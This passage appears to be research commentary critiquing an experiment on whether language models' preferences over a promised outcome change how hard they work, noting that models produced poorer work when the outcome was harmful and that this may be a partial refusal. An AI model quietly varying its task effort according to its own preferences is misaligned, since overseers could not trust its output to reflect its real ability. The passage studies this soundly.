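The experiment varied only the utility of the promised outcome. If a model treats the sponsor as fictional, or thinks that trying harder will not help it win, even a large utility will not affect its effort. Models did poorer work when the promised outcome was harmful, which shows that they respond to some promises. But training had probably taught them to avoid those outcomes, and the poorer work could be a partial refusal. An experimenter could also vary the model's belief that effort helps, by stating how likely better work is to win, and its belief that the sponsor is real, by actually making the donations and giving the model evidence of earlier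 ones.

The study also found that larger gaps in fitted utility did not lead to more wins. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the preferences were measured at temperature zero, where choices reveal little more than a ranking. In three of the four domains, even the low-utility outcomes were good, such as saving one person instead of a thousand. A stronger test would fit harmful and good outcomes on the same scale. If the utilities are irrelevant to effort, they should not predict which harmful outcomes lead to worse work once refusals are accounted for.

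Preferences might also affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.
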